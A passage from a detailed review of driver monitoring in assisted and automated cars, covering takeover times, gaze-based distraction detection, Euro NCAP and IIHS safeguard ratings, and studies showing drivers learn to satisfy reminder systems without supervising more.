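Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed the same drivers, so their paper is not an independent replication, but they cite independent work consistent with the result. In a 2019 study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, failed without warning when that vehicle braked. Its drivers took longer to brake than those using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect help. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found that high trust led to more collisions.

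*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, measured when drivers first looked at a hazard and when they first acted. Those supervising a hands-free car made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, with less time left before a collision. The evidence that they also differed in when they first looked was much weaker. One pedestrian event showed a significant difference, which may have been due to chance. This pattern could arise because drivers waited for the car to act or because they needed time to return to the controls.

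fka's simulator studies are harder to reconcile with Gothenburg. When a vehicle moved aside to reveal an obstacle, only about 4% of the events ended in an accident. The simulators may have given drivers more time, or less reason to trust the car. It is also possible that half an hour of near-perfect automation on an empty track produced an unusually high crash rate in Gothenburg. Victor and colleagues say that their results cannot establish how often this would happen in real traffic. The 28% is good evidence that watching the road is not enough, but a poor estimate of how often watchful drivers fail to act.

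### What the BlueCruise cameras recorded

In both of the 2024 BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, Ford's monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before impact. The driver in San Antonio looked at the centre screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for only 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Each look at the road reset the distraction timer, and the system recorded medium to high confidence that the driver was attentive. In Philadelphia, the system recorded, with high confidence, that the driver looked towards the road for the full five seconds. However, a photograph the system took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated this position in the same model of car and found that the system classed a driver looking at the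 phone as looking at the windscreen. Both cases mainly involved undetected visual distraction rather than cognitive disengagement, but they show that a recorded finding of "attentive" is weak evidence that a driver was paying attention.

### Inferring a mental state from the body

To detect cognitive disengagement, a car would need a bodily sign that changes when the driver's mind wanders and seldom changes for other reasons. Researchers have tried pupil size, skin conductance, heart activity and brain signals. Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *EyeCue* that electrical recordings of the brain are precise but require sensors attached to the body. Questionnaires and reaction tests can interrupt the drive. A camera can measure pupils without contact, but pupils also respond to light, which varies greatly on an ordinary trip. Much of the research therefore focuses on where drivers look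 and how widely their gaze moves.

In earlier studies, drivers' gaze tended to concentrate on the centre of the road when they were thinking hard about something else. Halin and colleagues tested this with 29 people in a driving simulator. Each drove the same route six times, at three levels of traffic complexity, with and without a voice reading out sums such as 83 + 42. They could switch adaptive cruise control on or off at any time.

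Over whole motorway stretches of about five minutes, however, drivers looked at the road centre less in drives with the sums (73.3% of the time) than in drives without them (76.1%). Halin and colleagues found that gaze narrowed while drivers were calculating and spread out in the gaps between sums. A monitor could therefore produce opposite results for the same drive, depending on the length of the period it analysed.

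The difference between the two percentages, 2.8 points, is also small compared with the standard deviation of individual scores, which was about 12.8 points. If the scores followed bell curves and the two kinds of drive were equally common, the best single cut-off would classify only about 54% of drives correctly, while guessing would get 50%. A system that had learned a particular driver's habits could do better.

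Driving assistance also narrows gaze. With adaptive cruise control on, the horizontal spread of gaze fell from 8.7 to 7.3 degrees. Mental arithmetic in light traffic narrowed it by almost the same amount, from 8.1 degrees between calculations to 6.6 during them. Drivers chose when to use cruise control and may have preferred easier stretches, so cruise control may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a monitor could not tell from a narrow gaze alone whether the driver was absorbed in a sum or had the assistance on.

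Knowing what the driver is looking at should reduce the ambiguity. *EyeCue* combines the driver's gaze with video of the road ahead. A driver waiting at a traffic light has good reason to stare at it, but one who stares at a parked car while driving straight ahead may be distracted. The model classifies the driver in each short clip as attentive or cognitively distracted. It reached 74.38% accuracy on a collection of 3,662 clips, more than 7 percentage points above the best of 11 other models, and stayed above 70% across different road types, times of day and weather.

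These results are useful, but the accuracy figure measures agreement with labels on recordings, and no one can check those labels against what the drivers were thinking. Zhang and colleagues took the clips from four existing collections, only one of which already had labels for cognitive distraction, and they acknowledge that such a hidden state is hard to label reliably. The method also requires data on which object the driver is looking at, which they suggest could come from lightweight eye-tracking glasses. A dashboard camera with a gaze error of several degrees might not be precise enough.

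An accuracy of 74% would also be frustrating in daily use. Suppose a driver's mind wanders for 6 minutes of an hour, and the system makes one judgment per minute that is correct 74% of the time, whether or not the driver is distracted. It would catch about 4 of the 6 distracted minutes and raise about 14 false alarms during the other 54. Roughly three out of four alarms would be wrong, probably more than most drivers would tolerate.

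In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues looked for warning signs in the half hour before the Gothenburg crashes. Three patterns were associated with crashing: little visual attention to the road, unusually concentrated gaze, and slow responses to attention reminders. An algorithm that combined all three classified the crashers very well and could run in real time in cars with eye trackers.

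Slow responses to reminders seem especially promising, because they might show that a driver has handed the task over to the car. The finding on concentrated gaze is a problem for existing checks, because a driver who stares fixedly at the road would easily pass them. But the Gothenburg data include only 21 crashes, all with one simulated system on one track. An algorithm trained on so few cases can fit accidental features of particular drivers, so it would need to predict crashes among new drivers before anyone relied on it.

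None of these methods directly measures what a driver expects the car to do. A driver might watch a garbage bag intently while waiting for the car to steer around it. A system such as *EyeCue* would presumably class that driver as attentive, which is correct in the sense that the driver is looking at the right object.

### Whether an incomplete check is still worth having

Defenders of driver monitoring can reply that it can save lives without detecting every failure. A driver looking at their lap cannot respond to a stopped lorry, whatever they believe about the car. If monitoring prevented a quarter of the fatal collisions in which police in Great Britain record distraction or fatigue, it would prevent up to 2.4% of all fatal collisions there. Deans and colleagues think police records understate the share of collisions that involve distraction or fatigue.

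The Gothenburg experiments offer some support for this. None of the 16 drivers who had the manual and reminders looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of the 30 in the baseline group. The two groups also received different instructions, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference.

The reply is a convincing case for fitting the monitors, because they prevent some crashes. Even on this argument, a passed check does not establish that the driver was supervising. Suppose that without monitoring, assisted cars would have 100 crashes, 60 with the driver looking away and 40 with the driver watching the road but mentally disengaged. A check that prevents half of the first group and none of the second leaves 70 crashes. The driver was watching the road in 40 of them, so that group's share rises from 40% to 57%. As the check gets better at keeping eyes on the road, a growing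 share of the remaining crashes will involve drivers whom the car had recorded as attentive.

The number of lives that driver monitoring saves also depends on what regulators permit in return for it. If they allow hands-free driving on more roads because a camera monitors the driver's eyes, any additional crashes reduce the net benefit, including those in which the driver sees the hazard but waits for the car to respond.

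## Ability to take over in time

A driver can be awake, belted, facing the road and holding the wheel, and still be unable to prevent a collision. These signs of readiness describe the driver's state, but the ability to take over also depends on how much time is left and on whether the car gives up control when the driver steers or brakes.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins when the driver notices a request or a hazard. The driver then has to look at the road, move hands and feet to the controls, understand the situation, choose between braking and steering, and act. Afterwards, the steering takes some time to settle. The steps overlap, so a driver may grip the wheel before understanding why the alarm sounded.

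Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, timed these steps on public roads. Thirty Volvo employees each received four takeover requests during an hour in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument cluster, where the request appeared, and then put their hands on the wheel. All of them switched the automation off within ten seconds. But they looked at the road less than in manual driving until 15 seconds after the request, and about 5% switched the automation off without having looked ahead. The attentiveness check in Regulation 157 would not necessarily stop them, because it does not apply to a driver who uses the off switch.

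Most studies reduce the sequence to a single number, the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Studies usually count an input once the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. The measurement therefore ends before the steering has settled, and a driver who swerves the wrong way can still have a short takeover time.

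### How long drivers take

The largest synthesis is a meta-analysis that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 and Zhang later included in *Taking Back the Wheel* (2021). It covers 129 studies and 520 takeover times, each the mean or median for a group of drivers. Liang and colleagues report that these times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they could hear or feel the request. They also took over sooner if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

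The spread in takeover times matters because a few slow responses pull the mean above the median. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal curve with that ratio, a common shape for such data, then a mean of 2.72 seconds implies that about 1.4% of drivers need more than 7 seconds and 0.2% need more than 10. If the mean rises to 5 seconds, those shares become roughly 17% and 5%.

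Drivers under no pressure take far longer to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator. They either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and were asked to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the newspaper readers took longer and varied more in their times.

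Takeover time partly reflects how much time drivers think they have. The longest of these times therefore don't show that anyone needed 25 seconds, since a driver with no reason to hurry may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers with 5 seconds available took 2.10 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 2.89. Eriksson therefore warns that if designers base the notice for routine handovers on results from emergencies, they may rush drivers into swerving or braking harshly when nothing requires it.

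A more basic objection is that the experiments don't resemble real driving. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, point out that 96% of the studies in the meta-analysis used a simulator, and that 93% of the takeover times followed a request. The median driving time was 36 minutes, which gave participants little time to become drowsy. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore mainly shows how quickly an alert volunteer responds to an alarm. Figures from real cars may not be more representative. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with an average of 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road.

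### Speed and quality

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied what happens after the driver takes over. It analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road centre for ten seconds.

On both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. When looking away had triggered the handover, drivers' gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regained control less well after these handovers than after the six-minute ones. The six-minute handovers were also more predictable, which may explain part of the difference.

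The speed of a takeover does not alone determine how well it goes. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, tested 75 drivers in a simulator that hid the road to different degrees during automated driving. The most extreme condition combined an opaque grey screen with a quiz. The view then returned with an alert for drivers to check the road and intervene if necessary. In critical events, the vehicle ahead braked hard three seconds later.

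Louw and colleagues found that drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to switch off the automation, but did not start to avoid the vehicle ahead any later. Late avoidance predicted collisions, but long takeover times did not. The researchers measured lateness by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In the events that ended in a collision, drivers began to brake or steer only after the time to collision had fallen below about 3.3 seconds. This suggests that a system should help drivers recognise the threat early, and that getting their hands back on the wheel a second sooner may achieve little by itself.

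Two of Pipkorn's test-track experiments are more encouraging. In one, 17 drivers were asked to take over five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks, and all of them got through without hitting a cone. The other repeated the event in which 21 of 76 drivers of an assisted car had crashed. This time the driving was automated, drivers received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have reached the object, and nobody crashed.

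Pipkorn argues that many simulator studies exaggerate the harm automation does because they issue the takeover request at the moment the hazard appears. Drivers then spend part of their time putting down a phone and finding the pedals, while the manual drivers they are compared with can act at once. An earlier request removes that disadvantage. It also makes clear who has to deal with whatever comes next, which was unclear in the assisted car because it gave no signal.

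### Regulation 157's ten seconds

Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, which seems to be enough for most people to switch the automation off. All the drivers in Pipkorn's study managed it on public roads. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended by various experimenters, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and found that they included an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself and 6 more as a buffer. The total, 8.65 seconds, is close to the ten that Huysamen and colleagues proposed.

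Ten seconds is a much less generous allowance for regaining full control. Drivers in Pipkorn's study took 15 seconds to return to normal attention to the road, and those in Merat's took more than half a minute to steer steadily. Drivers who have just taken over are likely to be worse at handling a second surprise, though they are not helpless.

As long as the car handles sudden hazards by itself, the main risk when a driver fails to take over within ten seconds is that the car stops on the motorway. The car has to handle those hazards because at 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in ten seconds, and many obstacles only become visible when they are much closer than that.

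De Winter and colleagues also question the usual experiment, in which drivers get seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect the obstacle from 233 metres away. A car that can do this reliably should also be able to brake, so handing a potentially lethal situation to a person makes little sense. For roadworks or a motorway exit, a map in the car may show the location in advance, and De Winter and colleagues see no reason to give drivers less than 20 seconds. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

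### When an assisted car gives no warning

In assisted driving, the car may fail to detect a hazard and so issue no takeover request. The driver then has to notice the problem unaided, and there is no upper limit on how long this first step of the takeover can take. Some drivers also wait because they expect the car to act. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of automated test vehicles, which found that humans initiated three quarters of them. Safety drivers often stepped in before the automation had detected a problem.

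Suppose an assisted car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) on a dry motorway. A stationary obstacle becomes visible 150 metres ahead, and the car doesn't detect it. Braking at a steady 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, takes 36.1² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 82 metres. The car covers the other 68 metres in 1.9 seconds, during which the driver must notice the obstacle, understand that the car is not reacting, and get a foot on the brake.

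| Delay before full braking | Distance left for braking | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 81 m | The car just stops |
| 2.5 s | 60 m | 67 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 42 m | 91 km/h |
| 4.2 s or more | None | 130 km/h |

An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has 0.4 seconds to spare. If the driver looks down just as the obstacle comes into view, the car hits it at full speed after 4.2 seconds, before Regulation 171's five-second limit requires any warning about the driver's gaze. A driver who looks away for the full five seconds and then reacts in 1.5 could stop in time only if the car were travelling at about 70 km/h or less.

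Steering instead of braking might let the driver begin half a second later, since moving three metres sideways and straightening up takes about 1.7 seconds if the sideways acceleration is 4 m/s² throughout. But the next lane has to be free, and checking it takes time. The car's emergency braking might also detect an object that its driver assistance missed, though both systems could miss it if they share a camera or radar.

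The example is deliberately unfavourable, since most obstacles on a straight motorway are visible from further away and most glances are short. Even so, it shows that a driver can satisfy every timing rule for gaze and still be unable to avoid a crash. Lowering the limit to two seconds would not solve the problem in this case, because the driver must also react within the 1.9 seconds available.

### Whether the car yields to the driver

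A driver who reacts in time also needs the car to respond to their input. If the steering assistance resists an evasive movement as though it were an error, the driver loses some of the time gained by reacting quickly. If it switches off after every small correction, drivers may learn not to intervene, or may not notice that they are now steering alone.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) tests for both problems under the heading Driving Collaboration. A tester or a steering robot turns the wheel smoothly one way and then the other over four seconds, at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The pothole test brings the car to about 15 cm from the lane edge, and the partial lane change takes it about half a metre over the line. The testers measure the peak torque in three runs with the steering assistance on and three with it off, and average each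 set.

| Peak torque with assistance on | Increase compared with assistance off | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 newton-metres or less | Any | 5 |
| More than 2.5 newton-metres | Up to 33% | 5 |
| More than 2.5 newton-metres | 33% to 67% | 3 |
| More than 2.5 newton-metres | 67% to 100% | 1 |
| More than 2.5 newton-metres | Over 100% | 0 |

The worse of the two manoeuvres determines the score. If a car needs 2.6 newton-metres of steering torque with the assistance off and 4 with it on, the increase is 54%, which earns 3 points. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 2.5 newton-metres is a pull of about 13 newtons at the rim, roughly a quarter of the 50 newtons that Regulation 79 permits.

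A car can earn another 20 points for how the assistance behaves, but only if the torque stays below 5 newton-metres. The assistance must keep working throughout the pothole manoeuvre. It may give way during a partial lane change, but must resume by itself once the car is back in its lane. In a full lane change, it must give way and then resume in the new lane.

A car with assisted driving can score for driver monitoring in its star rating only if it also earns at least half of the Driving Collaboration points, and low steering resistance alone can't earn that many. This requirement is sensible because monitoring a driver has little value if the car then resists what the driver does.

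The torque result measures the relevant quantity directly, which a finding that a driver is attentive does not. Its main limitation is that the manoeuvres are gentle. Steering around a pothole over four seconds is much more like an everyday correction than a sudden swerve at 130 km/h, so a good score does not show how the car would respond in an emergency.

### What monitoring can predict

Where a driver is looking when a takeover request comes helps predict how quickly they will respond. In Pipkorn's study on public roads, drivers were slower at every step of the response if they had been looking at a phone or something else unrelated to driving, and gaze was more strongly associated with their responses than practice was. Pipkorn suggests that cars could use gaze to decide when to issue a request and to prevent drivers from switching the automation off before they have looked ahead.

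Liang and colleagues compare the kinds of data a car could use to predict takeover time. They rate steering and pedal sensors, traffic conditions and the car's own system data as widely validated. They describe gaze as consistently validated in the text but rate it as "emerging" in their comparison table, where they also call it a strong predictor of delay. Heart rate and similar signals from wearable devices are also rated "emerging", and movement easily disturbs them. These ratings reflect how reliably studies have reproduced an effect, not how large it is. They call for direct comparisons between the inputs, so it remains unclear how much gaze data would improve a prediction that already uses traffic conditions and the time available.

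Predicting the quality of a takeover is harder, partly because researchers do not agree on what quality is. The same review lists 38 indicators of it, from sideways acceleration to the driver's comfort, and these can conflict. A driver who brakes abruptly may keep a longer time to collision, which some researchers count as good performance, but others object that the stop is unnatural and uncomfortable. Louw and colleagues also found that takeover time is largely independent of how well drivers avoid a collision. If so, a monitor that predicts takeover time perfectly might be little help in predicting collision avoidance.

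The situation outside the car can affect a takeover more than the driver's state. In the simulator study *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a stationary crash scene. Drivers did this with no other task, during a conversation or during a memory task. The type of hazard influenced their takeovers most. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians, and faster and steadier ones for the crash scene. The extra tasks had smaller effects on vehicle control, while skin conductance, heart rate variability and brain activity showed less regular patterns.

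An older experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose figures Liang and colleagues reproduce, had similar results. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Adding a phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. A phone conversation leaves drivers' eyes free, however, so reading or texting could delay them more.

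A camera pointed at the driver's face does not record the traffic. To estimate whether the driver could take over safely, the car would have to combine the camera data with the car's speed, the surrounding vehicles and the distance to the hazard. In assisted driving, the driver is most needed when the car has not detected the hazard, and in that case the distance to it is unavailable.

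## How warnings and lockouts change driver behaviour

Warnings from a driver monitoring system change the behaviour the system measures. A driver warned for looking away may start to supervise more, as intended, or may learn which action ends the warning and how long they have until the next one, without supervising any more than before. The two responses overlap because the action that ends a warning, such as looking at the road, can also be part of supervising.

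Both responses make the check pass more often, so they look the same in the monitor's own records. The hypothetical check introduced earlier passed 95% of the moments when the driver was supervising and 60% of the moments when the driver was not. The table shows two possible outcomes once the check starts triggering warnings.

| | Before warnings | Drivers supervise more | Drivers learn to pass |
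|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised moments in 1,000 | 900 | 940 | 900 |
| Pass rate when not supervising | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Total passes | 915 | 929 | 945 |
| Confidence after a pass that the driver is supervising | 93.4% | 96.1% | 90.5% |

The check passes most often in the last column, where supervision has not improved. A pass there provides almost no information, because one could be 90% confident without it. Researchers have to observe drivers by some other means, such as video, to find out which change has occurred.

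### A month of reminders in a Tesla

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have run two such studies. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had never used assisted driving each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's assisted driving system, Autopilot, used steering torque as a sign that the driver was holding the wheel. The first reminder was a message and a flashing light on the centre screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

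The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first stage.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

First-stage reminders rose by 26% over the month, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The estimate for escalated warnings is based on only 72 events, so the true fall could plausibly be between 23% and 83%.

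Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Looks away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, no faster than before, but they let go again roughly a second sooner once a reminder had ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the reminder sequence and used the gaps to do other things.

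Growing trust in the car could explain part of this, since no comparison group drove without reminders. But trust alone would hardly explain why escalated warnings became rarer. Drivers seem to have learned to respond before the tones began. The analysis covers only the seconds around each reminder, so it does not show that drivers were more distracted over whole trips.

By the study's estimates, drivers spent about 8% more time under warnings per 1,000 miles, but over 60% less time in escalated sequences, which typically lasted about 16 seconds. If one long lapse is more dangerous than several short ones, as the earlier arithmetic on glances suggests, drivers may have been somewhat safer in week 4 even though they set off more reminders.

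### Distraction with the hands on the wheel

Drivers can also comply with a steering-wheel check while becoming more distracted. In the other study, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks. Pilot Assist, the car's assisted driving system, monitored only the steering wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, which divided the drivers into three groups. In the table, a driver counts as distracted when handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

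| Group | Time distracted with assistance on, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Both hands off the wheel, weeks 3–4 | Hours of assisted driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 2.0% | 7.9 |

Without assistance, the same people were distracted between 10% and 19% of the time. The threefold increases in groups A and B are based on an hour or less of assisted driving by each group in the second fortnight, and group A's increase could be due to chance. Group A's drivers are also the same drivers as in the 2021 study by Reagan and colleagues described earlier. Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

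Only group C had escalating warnings, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that became more insistent. This group also drove much more than the others, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. These differences make it hard to conclude that escalation failed. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says the researchers could not be sure that the software explained the differences in results. The warnings also concerned hands on the wheel, so they gave drivers little reason to put down a phone. Commenting on both studies, IIHS president David Harkey said that people who learn to equate paying attention with a small steering input will provide exactly that input.

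### The Autopilot recall

The software in the Tesla study dated from 2021 and 2022, when the US road safety agency NHTSA was investigating Autopilot crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers. In many of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to see the hazard, but the actual driver braked or steered late or not at all.

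In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering assistance, and suspended access for those who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion. In spring 2026, NHTSA was escalating a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assisted driving system, after a series of crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

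Since 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving has been able to use the cabin camera in place of steering input when the camera has a clear view of the driver's eyes. This addresses the weakness the Volvo study exposed, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

### Safeguard ratings

In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards on assisted driving systems. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of the 14 systems tested, 11 were rated poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. None earned the top rating of good.

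Under the tests, the car should warn the driver in two ways, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of detecting that their eyes are off the road or their hands are not ready to steer. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Politis, Brewster and Pollick in which people were more likely to respond when several kinds of alert came at once. Teammate warned the test driver after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not give even two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

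If the driver still does not respond, the car should begin to slow within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the assistance off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' Super Cruise did all three. Three other systems took no emergency action.

A well-designed warning sequence is of little use if the monitor does not detect the lapse that should trigger it. Ford's BlueCruise met every requirement for attention reminders, but in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes described earlier, the monitor had classed both drivers as attentive.

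The ratings apply to particular models and software versions, and IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the recall. IIHS may not have done a second round of safeguard ratings, since its headlines from May to October 2026 mention no new ones.

### Lockouts and repeated disengagement

A reminder barely inconveniences an inattentive driver, but a lockout takes away the convenience that made inattention attractive. In a 2024 survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. The Tesla results fit this, since drivers accepted a greater number of mild reminders but avoided the stages that led to a lockout.

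The 14 Tesla drivers had 16 lockouts, nine in the first week and one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects how one person adapted. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, perhaps because they had not understood the message. Mueller and colleagues suggest that lockouts deter the drivers most prone to long lapses and barely affect others.

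UNECE Regulation 171 requires a strategy that disables the assistance for drivers who repeatedly or persistently fail to stay engaged, and keeps it disabled until the next time the car starts. Its rule on repeated short looks away, described earlier, does not require this lockout.

Euro NCAP's grading of assisted driving rewards a quicker lockout. A car earns 4 bonus points if it locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after three visual distractions within at most 30 minutes. The bonus cannot raise the score for detecting distraction above its maximum of 20, so it helps only cars that lost points for weaker detection, and their lockouts will also trigger less reliably.

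Requiring three distractions before a lockout protects drivers from occasional camera errors. If the camera wrongly flags an attentive driver once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of three or more false flags in a given half hour is about 1.4%. At four false flags an hour, it rises to 32%. But real errors are not random. A driver whose eyelids or glasses confuse the camera may get repeated false flags and lose the assistance on most trips, while other drivers never have the problem.

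### Euro NCAP's balance rule

Strong assistance can encourage drivers to disengage, so Euro NCAP gives credit for it only as far as the car also keeps them involved. The grading awards up to 100 points for Vehicle Assistance, which covers steering and speed control, and up to 100 for Driver Engagement, but counts only the lower of the two scores. Safety Backup, which covers sensor failures, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance, can add up to 100 more.

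Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 70 for engagement and 75 for backup. Because the assistance score is capped at the engagement score, the car's total is 70 + 75 = 145, which earns the grade "Good". Without the cap, the total would be 165 and the grade "Very Good". Improving the steering further won't raise the total until the manufacturer raises the engagement score.

Driver monitoring makes up only a quarter of that engagement score, however. The rest comes from the information given to buyers, the displays that show whether assistance is on, and how the car responds when the driver steers. A car with full marks for these and none for monitoring would score 75, so the cap would not affect it unless its assistance scored more than that. Once the engagement score matches the assistance score, a better monitor also adds nothing to the total. The rule described earlier, which gives a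 car points in the star rating only if it earns at least half the monitoring points, puts more direct pressure on manufacturers.

### Later warnings and earlier braking

Euro NCAP lets a car wait longer to warn a distracted driver when assistance is on. A warning that normally comes after 3 seconds may be delayed to as much as 4.5 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 163 metres before the later warning, compared with 108 metres before the normal one. The timing must depend on the situation, such as whether pedestrians or cyclists are present or a vehicle ahead is close. In at least one kind of critical situation, such as complex traffic, the warning must come as early as it does in manual driving.

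The longer delay spares drivers some warnings when the car is driving well. It also gives them longer to do something else, and they may learn the new interval, as the Tesla drivers appear to have done. Varying the interval with traffic should make it harder to learn, but Autopilot's sequence already varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, and drivers still adapted.

The car can also respond without requiring anything from the driver. Euro NCAP awards points for this only if the car triggers its forward collision warning or automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. The earlier trigger must apply at least when the car approaches a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle or a slower car. It must take effect within one second of the driver continuously looking away, well before any distraction warning.

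At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 24 km/h if it started braking 200 milliseconds later. The gain from acting earlier is modest but worthwhile, and a false detection does little harm, since an attentive driver gets the warning or braking only slightly early.

For lane support, the more serious error is classifying a distracted driver as attentive. When the car classifies a driver as attentive, it may make its lane warnings and corrections less sensitive, or suppress them, to avoid annoying someone who means to cross the line. A driver who is reading a phone but classified as watching the road could lose that help when they need it.

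### False alarms against missed lapses

A more sensitive monitor catches more lapses but also warns more drivers who are doing nothing wrong. If a missed lapse does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the probability of a lapse exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At that threshold, most warnings could well be false.

This calculation treats each warning as a separate event, but a driver who has had 30 false alarms may ignore the 31st warning or stop using the system. False alarms can therefore make later lapses more dangerous.

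In the Tesla study, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video, and in eight of the nine lockouts in which the hands could be seen. Some of these drivers may still have been inattentive, and a hand resting on the wheel is not necessarily holding it. But the torque sensor was often wrong about whether the driver's hands were touching the wheel.

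False alarms also distract drivers. During first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, while the share spent looking at the centre screen rose from 12% to 32%. Over a three-second reminder, drivers therefore watched the road for about 0.6 seconds less. A vibration, or a message closer to the driver's line of sight, might be less distracting.

One remedy is to match the response to the strength of the monitor's evidence. Slightly earlier automatic braking is reasonable on weak evidence, a gentle reminder needs somewhat stronger evidence, and a lockout needs stronger evidence still. Euro NCAP's rules on warnings partly follow this logic. Once a driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, a car that also adjusts its emergency systems may suppress further warnings until the next journey. That reduces annoyance, but a driver who keeps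 looking away then gets no further reminder to watch the road. The rules also let the car end its response to drowsiness or other impairment when there is good evidence that the state has passed, partly to allow for false detections, but the driver can't restore the normal settings by hand.

### Whether monitoring reduces crashes

None of the available crash studies isolates the effect of driver monitoring. Most compare cars that have assisted driving with cars that don't. Because the monitoring comes with the assistance, a harmful effect of one could hide a benefit of the other.

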